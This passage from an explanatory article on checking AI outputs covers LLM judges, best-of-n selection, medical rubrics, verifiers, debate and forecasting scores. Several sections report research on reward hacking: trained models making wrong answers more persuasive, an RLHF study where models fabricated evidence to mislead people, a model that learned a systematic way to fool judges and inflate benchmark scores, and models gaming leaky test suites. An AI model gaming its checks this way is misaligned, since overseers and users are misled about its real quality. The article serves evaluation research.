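| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. The panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama, its strictest member, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The table shows the run with the smallest effect, and the panel accepted an average of 65% over three runs.

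Using the panel as the training reward didn't help either. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

#### How far the result applies

The gap was much smaller when the model could reason before answering. In one run on a related set of questions, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was 8.6 points, out of a possible 16.4. The judge was still unreliable, accepting 54% of wrong answers, but the model gave fewer of them.

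Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both the model and the judge. Three of five runs showed the same inflation and two showed none, so this kind of training doesn't always lead to reward hacking.

Zhou worked alone and trained only small models, mostly on school arithmetic. The low accuracy was also artificial, since Qwen3-4B can solve about 93% of these problems when allowed to work them out. With its reasoning suppressed, the model had little chance of earning more reward by being right. Even training on the correct answers gained only 3 points. In ordinary training, a model can often earn more reward both by getting more answers right and by making its wrong answers more convincing. This experiment can't show how much each would contribute.

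### Choosing the best of many answers

Reward hacking can happen without any training. Developers often have a model write several answers to a question and return the one a judge scores highest, a method called *best-of-n*.

Suppose a system is right 30% of the time and its judge has *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.5. A single answer passes 62% of the time. If the system writes 16 answers and returns one that the judge accepts, the pass rate will be nearly 100%, and about 44% of the returned answers will be right (0.27/0.62). Selection therefore raises accuracy from 30% to about 44%, but the gap between pass rate and accuracy grows from 32 points to about 56.

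This assumes that every attempt has the same 30% chance of being right. In practice the chance varies by question, and on some questions all 16 answers will be wrong, so selection can only find a wrong answer that passes.

Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write and then judge 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and used hidden tests to check which ones worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

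*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a *winner's curse*. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often one the judge overrated.

A larger pool can make the chosen answers worse. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score because of a flaw in the judge. A pool of four will contain such an answer about 0.4% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time. So the judge usually picks one of the better ordinary answers from a small pool, but picks a worthless one more often as the pool grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes earlier work in which quality commonly rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. Combining several scoring models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large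 Language Models* shows that quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises.

Developers can also cause reward hacking by revising a model's instructions. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt led a model to use its judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not improve.

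Revising an answer to follow a judge's criticisms can also make it worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers in response to a judge that hadn't seen the task. The share of the task's requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without giving it any criticism, the share reached 87%. Criticism from a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much damage as criticism from the judge that saw neither.

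### Having the judge answer first

As a possible remedy, Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was uncertain. On a sample of the test questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and counted the candidate answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could see the candidate answer throughout. Its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and its own answer was right 97% of the time.

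If the judge works independently, it will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Let *s* be the share of problems that the judge solves, among those the model got wrong. The judge can match a wrong answer only on the problems it fails to solve, so

F ≤ 1 − s

Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems, which limits *F* to about 7% if the judge works independently. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. The 71.9% with the first set of instructions was about ten times the limit, so the answer the judge was shown must have influenced its own.

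Zhou also used this method as the training reward, with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problems. The judge accepts only answers that match its own, so one that solves 30% of the problems would reject most right answers and could have a false-positive rate of up to 70%. On the coding problems, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

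An average score can also hide the problems that matter. Suppose a judge and a model both answer "π/2" to all eight integrals in the series that ends with x/15. Both get the first seven right and the eighth wrong. The judge accepts the model's wrong answer because it made the same mistake, so *s* is 0 and *F* is 100%.

Part of the improvement may also come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 with its reasoning mode on. It may not matter in practice which change helped, but judging this way takes more compute.

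The remedy is hardest to apply where people most need a judge. A developer could use a judge's answers as the answer key if the judge can already solve nearly every problem, but a judge that is worse than the model will reject many of the model's best answers. The method also needs a final answer that can be matched, which an assessment of the driving charge doesn't have.

### Training on human approval

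Researchers had already looked for the same effect with human judges. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings of answers, train a *reward model* to predict those ratings, and train the language model to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

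The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students, who could run their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

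Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often people approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training, and how much their overall approval rate rose.

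| Task | Reward based on | F before | F after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of answers to this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading | General preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the students' tests. When the researchers rewarded models for actually being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

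#### A problem with the training setup

Other researchers cited these results as evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task had been almost impossible. The training program had cut the passages so short that about 87% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input didn't include the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

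Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model, gave both models the full passage and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer language model but again withheld the information missing from the original run, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

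Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates people not having time to check a long article.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would stop being misled. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the original experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Like Zhou's model, the reading model had little chance of earning more reward by being right, so it could earn more mainly by becoming more convincing.

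### Judges that pass a test but fail in training

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of ground truth. They trained smaller judges on its scores, used those judges to provide rewards for training other models, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting models.

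Some of the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first. Models trained on these judges' scores eventually received almost the highest possible reward, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

Models trained on the verdicts of judges that reasoned before scoring got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned a systematic way to fool judges instead of fulfilling the requests. The researchers found this method in all 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against it didn't help.

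The same method worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. From the benchmark results alone, this small model would appear to be one of the best writers available.

Tests before training had not revealed this difference between the judges. Krippendorff's alpha for agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 0.90 for a judge that used a rubric but scored without reasoning, and 0.89 for one that reasoned. Training against the first led to ordinary reward hacking, while training against judges of the second kind produced models that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. A test on existing answers is a poor guide to what will happen in training, because training produces answers that weren't in the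 test.

### Gaming a verifier

On some tasks, developers can avoid judges by using a *verifiable reward*, which a verifier computes by, for example, running tests on a program. Models can exploit errors in these rewards too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes this problem in tasks where a model must infer a rule from labelled examples. Suppose the numbers 4, 10 and 16 are labelled "yes" and 7 and 9 are labelled "no". The model should find a rule such as "even numbers are yes", but models often just list the label for each example. A verifier that checks only those five numbers will accept the list, even though the list gives no way to label 12.

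Random errors in a verifier's verdicts tend to do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong verdict a random 10% of the time. Right answers are then rewarded 90% of the time and wrong answers 10% of the time, so training still favours right answers. But if a test suite leaves out a case, it will accept the same faulty program every time, and that program gets the same reward as a correct one. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites experiments in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training, and others in which consistent errors slowed learning or made it collapse.

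Zhang measured the effect of gaps in the tests of a real programming benchmark, MBPP, which has about three tests per task. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing about 100 extra tests per task. Zhang repeated this five times and specified the main analyses in advance.

The original tests inflated the reward by about 8 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed them but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the original tests did only 0.2 points worse than the other model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training. The untrained model already wrote the same faulty programs, so training seems to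 have rewarded its existing mistakes without teaching it to look for gaps in the tests.

This is a much milder result than Zhou's, perhaps because persuasive writing can sway a judge but not a test suite. However, Zhang's models were small and trained for only 400 steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about the general effect of training with verifiable rewards. Some find that it only carries over the reward hacking a model already does, while others find that it makes reward hacking much more common.

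Even a verifier that never misjudges an answer may reward bad reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied decisions made by fixed rules, where a program can compute the right decision and every minimal set of facts that justifies it. A verifier that checked only the decision was no better than chance at choosing a faithful explanation over an unfaithful one. The paper also tested a verifier that checked explanations but tended to accept too many. Training against it produced worse results than training with the exact reward in every repetition, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

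## How can open-ended tasks be made easier to check?

Someone judging whether the argument for the driving charge is convincing has no answer key, but could check it against a list of points that a good assessment should cover, compare its predictions with later traffic counts, search it for contradictions or look up its figures. These methods replace one broad question with narrower ones that are easier to answer. How much they help depends on how well the narrower answers indicate whether the argument is convincing.

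### Listing what a good answer should contain

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. Scores below 0 count as 0.

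*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician treating a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint. The patient has received clotting factor, but their blood pressure is still dropping. The rubric for this example has four criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 |
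| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 |

The reply recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but it gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help. It therefore earned 7 − 10 = −3 of a possible 25 points, and its score was 0. If it had opened with the call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68.

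Suppose another reply calls for help, mentions fluids and recommends a dose 100 times too high. The last criterion, worth 8 points, requires a specific dose but doesn't state the right one. A grader that applied it literally would give this dangerous reply 25/25, but only 17/25 if the dose were left out. A grader with medical knowledge might withhold the 8 points, but it would be using its own judgement rather than the rubric.

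In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubrics miss such errors. They had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, and another model inserted one medical error into each answer without seeing the rubric. They repeated this for up to 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

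When a model graded the original and altered answers with HealthBench's rubrics, the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues counted 1 for each pair in which the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when the altered answer scored higher. The average was 0.599, and 0.5 would mean that the rubrics didn't separate the two kinds of answer. The original therefore won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11, the result was close to chance.

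Inserted errors may differ from those models make on their own, and some of o3's original answers may already have been wrong. But wrong doses were among the errors rubrics missed most often, and clinicians agreed that these errors mattered.

Rubrics caught more errors when they named specific facts. In a related experiment on another set of medical questions, removing the criteria about specific facts lowered the average for the hardest errors from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%. A physician can write the correct dose into a rubric but can't list every false statement a model might add. Most criteria describe what a reply should include. Of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied to Google's AI-written search summaries, only 30% described content to avoid.

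Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each type of error. The grader then caught 91% of the invented studies and statistics, but it often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

### How well models apply a rubric

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' verdicts on whether replies met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts.

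To avoid rewarding a grader that always answers "met", HealthBench calculates one F1 score for "met" and another for "not met", then averages the two. Such a grader would score 0.87 and 0, for an average of 0.44. GPT-4.1, the model HealthBench used for grading, scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

More recent models, at least the cheaper ones, don't do much better. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three such models agreed with the majority of physicians on 70% to 80% of verdicts on a sample of HealthBench replies. If 77% of the verdicts in this sample were also "met", always answering "met" would have agreed with the majority more often than two of the three models did.

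Disagreements about single criteria can add up to large differences in a reply's score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, but their scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A single reply's score is much less reliable than an average over thousands of replies, where such differences mostly cancel out unless the graders share a tendency to be lenient or strict.

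Clearer questions may reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

Splitting criteria into smaller ones can also help. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a grader that applied broad principles with one that answered many small yes-or-no questions. Agreement with six clinical experts was higher for the second grader, with a kappa of 0.79 compared with 0.43. But if a rubric doesn't mention dosage, a grader and an expert can agree on every item and still both give full marks to an answer that recommends an overdose.

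### Testing the grader with answers of known quality

Before trusting a grader, an evaluator can test it on answers that should get full marks or none. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) did this for German law in *GPBAM*. Their benchmark, GPBam, has 81 practice cases from a University of Passau course that prepares students for the state examination. A model reads about 900 words of facts and must write a complete legal opinion. Three model judges score the opinion by comparing it with a reference solution, and the median of their scores is the final score. The reference solutions average about 7,000 words.

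Zubaer and colleagues gave the judges three kinds of control answer for each case. The reference solution scored 100 every time. The reference solution to a different case, expert legal writing on the wrong question, scored 0, and so did a restatement of the facts. The judges therefore didn't give marks for legal style alone. They also gave none for repeating the facts, unlike the QEDBench judge that gave partial credit for a copy of the problem and an error message.

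As Zubaer and colleagues point out, these controls are the easy cases. A judge that has the reference solution needs no legal knowledge to detect that an answer is about something else. The 32 models they tested averaged between 4.8 and 76.4, so nearly all real answers fall between the controls. For the best model, Claude Opus 5, the three judges' averages were 70, 74 and 90, and the controls can't show which is most accurate.

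A harder control would change one step of the reference solution, as Farrow and colleagues did with medical answers, to measure how many marks the judges deduct. Another control would use a sound solution that takes a different approach from the reference. The judges are instructed to accept such solutions, but none of the three controls tests whether they do.

Parts of an open-ended answer can be checked by counting. The reference solutions cite an average of 52 legal provisions, while the models cited about 14.5. Zubaer and colleagues also ranked the models by how far their citations overlapped with those in the reference solutions, and the order was almost the same as the judges' (a correlation of 0.94). This supports the judges' ranking somewhat, but the judges had been told to consider citations, so the two measures aren't independent.

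### Testing whether a solution helps with related problems

A researcher who can't tell whether a solution is right can test whether it helps a model solve related problems whose answers are known. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of this kind called Consequence-Based Utility. The researcher gives a model the original problem and a candidate solution, then asks it to solve the related problems. If the solution is right, its method should help with them.

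One example problem requires counting certain subsets, called left cells, of a group of symmetries. The correct answer is 11,504. A wrong solution answers 170 because it assumes that the number of left cells equals the number of irreducible representations, which are a different kind of object. A related problem asks for the number of left cells in another group. A model that copies the wrong solution's method will count the wrong objects again.

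The utility of a solution C is the model's average accuracy on the related problems after reading it:

U(C) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/n

Here aᵢ is the share of correct attempts at related problem i. If the model solves two related problems 80% and 60% of the time after reading one solution, that solution's utility is 0.7. If another solution leads to rates of 30% and 10%, its utility is 0.2, and it is more likely to be wrong than the first.

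Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 research-level problems written by university mathematicians, who also wrote one or two related problems for most of the originals. Each original problem had one expert solution and nine model solutions, four of them right and five wrong. The table compares two uses of GPT-OSS-120B. As a judge, it rated each solution from 1 to 10. For the utility score, it tried to solve the related problems.

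| | Judge | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked solution is right | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| Right solution ranks above a wrong one (ties count half) | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| Expert's solution scores above the average wrong one | 48.6% | 82.9% |

Each method used 64 attempts, so the gain didn't come from more computing. The last row may explain why the judge did worse. Experts often write tersely, and about half the time the judge scored their correct solutions below the average wrong one. When the researchers examined 112 wrong solutions with above-average ratings from the judge but below-average utility scores, they found that 71% left out steps a reader would need to apply the solution, an omission that a judge can overlook.

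On a set of easier contest problems, the judge did better than the utility score. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the judge's top choice was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the utility score. The utility score is uninformative when the related problems are so easy that the model solves them whichever solution it reads, or so hard that it fails regardless.

The method also needs related problems with known answers, and the mathematicians received about $600 for each set of problems and solutions. Son and colleagues tried having a model write the related problems instead. On questions based on published papers, the utility score's top choice was right 72% of the time, compared with 45% for the judge's. But models had also decided which solutions counted as right, so this is weaker evidence.

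A wrong solution can get a high utility score if its mistake doesn't affect the related problems. Suppose a solution to the integral ending in x/15 relies on the inference that the answer must be π/2 because every shorter product gave π/2. That solution would help a model solve the integral ending in x/11, where the answer is π/2, but would mislead it on the one ending in x/17. Whoever chooses the related problems therefore has to guess where a solution might go wrong.

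### Scoring predictions once the outcome is known

Some answers to open-ended tasks can be checked later against what happens. Si and colleagues did this when they had researchers carry out ideas that others had rated. Forecasting is a simpler way to do it. For example, part of the argument for the driving charge could be restated as a forecast that there is an 80% chance buses in the centre will be at least 10% faster a year after the charge begins.

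The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the buses do get that much faster and 0.8² = 0.64 if they don't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Exaggerating doesn't pay on average. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

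q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p = q. So a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability, and persuasive writing does not affect the score.

A single outcome is weak evidence of forecasting skill, though. Suppose two models forecast a series of events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One model always gives a probability of 70% and the other always gives 90%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25, where lower is better. But the overconfident model gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The expected gap between their average scores would reach two standard errors only after about 84 independent events.

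The model must also have had no access to reports of the events, or a good score may only reflect recall of the news. A Brier score also doesn't test the reasons for a forecast. For example, a model could correctly predict faster buses but give fewer cars as the reason, when the actual cause was new bus lanes.

Some forecasts never get an answer. If the city rejects the charge, nobody will find out whether it would have made the buses faster.

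### Looking for contradictions

The test that showed the US election forecasts were inconsistent also works when one event depends on another. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the city will introduce the charge and a 70% chance that, if it does, the buses will get faster. The chance that both happen should then be 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If the model gives 20% when asked for the chance of both, at least one of its three forecasts must be wrong.

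Paleka and Sudhir measure how serious such a contradiction is by finding consistent forecasts that would score better whatever happens. Suppose each forecast scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so that higher is better, and the forecast that depends on the charge doesn't count if the city rejects it. Their formulas replace 60%, 70% and 20% with 51.6%, 57.8% and 29.8%, so that the last number is the product of the other two. The total score rises by about 0.059 whether the city introduces the charge and buses get faster, introduces it and they don't, or rejects it. The model could therefore have scored better without knowing anything more about the city.

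As in the election example, passing the test doesn't show that the forecasts are right. A model that answers "π/2" to all eight integrals is also perfectly consistent. Asking several models instead of one doesn't solve this, because models often make the same mistakes.

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, apply a similar check to arguments. They split a response into statements and have a model label whether earlier statements support each later one. A program then traces the support backwards, and passes a statement only if some set of earlier statements supports it and every statement in that set traces back to the information in the question.

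For example, an argument might be that pollution in the centre will fall because the charge will cut traffic by a fifth and cars cause most of that pollution. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but if nothing in the question or earlier in the argument supports the figure of a fifth, the program flags both that figure and the conclusion.

Kohli and colleagues tested this on a model's reasoning about 40 real clinical cases, which two physicians had labelled statement by statement. Ordinary model judges, asked directly whether each statement was trustworthy, accepted 59% to 96% of the statements the physicians considered faulty. The physicians' standard was strict, because partly true or inconclusive statements also counted as faulty. Kohli and colleagues report that tracing the support gave a more reliable signal. Tracing doesn't check facts, though, and they acknowledge that later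 steps can still pass if they follow logically from a false premise.

### Judges that look for evidence

Checking a premise usually requires evidence from outside the answer. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can run programs, inspect files and look things up.

Suppose a coding agent has written the function that counts working days and reports that all its tests pass. One model lists the claims in the agent's record of its work. A second lists what the task requires, using only the task description and basic information about the original files. It isn't given the agent's record, so the agent's claims can't lead it to treat passing the supplied tests as enough. A third model looks for requirements that are missing or too strict. Other models then propose a check for each requirement, carry it out and review the result. One check might be to run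 the function on dates either side of 29 February.

An ordinary program then combines the results by fixed rules. It marks the work as refuted if conclusive evidence shows that the work breaks a necessary requirement, and it doesn't count a crashed check as a pass. The output is a "certificate" that records each requirement and the evidence for it, so a person can repeat the checks.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each task had five attempts, and official tests had already shown which succeeded. The system had to choose the best attempt without seeing those results. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the choice mattered only for these. The system chose a successful attempt on 30 of them. A judge that used the same model but only scored the written record of each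 attempt did so on 24.

This comparison may make the system look better than it is. Sun and colleagues counted a success if any of the top-ranked attempts had passed, but attempts with equally good certificates stay tied, so a user would have to choose between them and might pick one that failed. The written-record judge also came closer to the system's result in its best published run, which used a different model and scored about 28 of the 36.

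Evidence can still be misleading if a model overlooks a requirement or proposes a check that doesn't test it. Models don't give the final verdict, but they still choose which requirements to check and judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

For medical answers, Farrow and colleagues tried a simpler method on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. A model split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of cases, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the originals. If they were mostly false alarms, a hospital that rejected every flagged answer would discard more than half of its good ones.

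### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Each model has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's argument, which helps the judge. On the lease question, one model might argue for an expense of $7,875 and the other for $3,000. A judge who knows no accounting might accept either argument alone. But if the first model points out that the $3,000 is only the first of three payments and that nine of the lease's 24 months fall in 2023, the judge has specific claims to check.

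Debate is only useful if false answers are harder to defend than to expose. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers by hiding those answers and measuring how often the judge chooses correctly with and without a debate. They can also compare debate with a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer, to see whether the opponent makes a difference or the judge just benefits from more information.

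The evidence on debate is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the result stated in its title, so success with human judges doesn't show that a model can replace them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weak judges whose verdicts are used as rewards, but it also cites an earlier study in which one round of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. The two 2026 findings may be compatible, because a judge could give slightly better rewards on average and still fail to correct many of its mistakes.

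A debate also can't produce an answer that neither side proposes. If one model argues that the integral ending in x/15 is π/2 and the other argues for π/4, the judge will choose a wrong answer however well the debate goes.

### Separating settled questions from disputed ones

Experts who disagree about the main question in their field may still agree about many smaller ones. Oesterheld and colleagues used this to build a dataset of questions about decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices. Many of their questions are variations on Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box. It has put $1 million in a second box only if it predicted that you would leave the first box behind. You can't see inside the second box, and you have to decide whether to take both boxes or only the second.

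Causal decision theorists say you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in them and the first box is worth an extra $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theorists say you should take only the second, because choosing it is strong evidence that it contains the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation gives

- second box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
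- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, but they agree that evidential decision theory recommends taking only the second box, and anyone can check the two sums. A model that gets the recommendation or the sums wrong has made a mistake, whichever choice is rational.

The dataset therefore has "capability" questions, which have an accepted answer, and "attitude" questions, on which decision theorists disagree. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the dataset, gives an example of an attitude question about whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

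An evaluator can mark the capability questions with an answer key and report the attitudes separately, without calling them right or wrong. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures how similar two models are by how often their answers match, which doesn't require a key. Two models that answered at random would match on about 34% of the questions.

Deciding which questions are settled takes judgement. The same paper describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and waking up late, and lists whether waking up late causes heart attacks as an attitude question. Most readers would say no, since the gene explains both. An evaluator who treats a settled question as a matter of attitude will miss a real mistake, and one who does the reverse will mark a model down for holding a view that many experts share.

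For the driving charge, an answer key could cover the traffic figures and the logic, but not how much a night-shift nurse's extra costs should count against cleaner air. A model could match the key on every question and still argue badly about the nurse's costs.

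## Does skill on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

An official in the city considering the driving charge reads that a model earned full marks on the mathematics olympiad, and concludes that she can rely on its judgement of whether the argument for the charge is convincing. Readers of benchmarks often make this inference because many of the best-known scores are for tasks that a program or an examiner can check, and much of what people want from a model can't be checked that way.

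Skill on checkable tasks probably carries over to some extent. To assess an argument, a model may have to do arithmetic, keep track of which premises support which conclusion and notice when two figures conflict, and it needs the same skills to solve an olympiad problem. Practice on problems with known answers may also teach a model to check a step before building on it, which would help with any argument.

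Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects skill on checkable tasks to carry over to open-ended ones because of how earlier language models developed. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern with a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks training with rewards will also produce skills that generalize as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

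The main reason to doubt that skill carries over is that developers can train a model only on what they can score. A model trained on integrals gets no reward for weighing a night-shift nurse's travel costs sensibly, and if it does this badly, no test will show it. Developers can use a judge's scores instead, but Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit, and more prone to shared errors, the less they rest on independent evidence. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes the usual result for open-ended writing as fluent but low-quality text.

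Open-ended tasks also differ in how well people can judge them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but nearly everyone can tell whether it does. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because people make systematic errors when judging them.

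This matters for Amodei's argument because models already write well, which could be evidence that skill transfers from mathematics and code. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback explains this skill better, since people can judge writing reliably enough for such training to work. If so, good writing is weak evidence of how models will do on tasks where people's feedback is unreliable.

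### Wei's claim about verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily people can verify the results. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli is easy, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

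Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can be checked at once
- the check tracks quality closely
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

People can improve these conditions with advance work, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly calls verifiability the best predictor of what AI will learn to do, because a model can practise a task when its answers can be checked.

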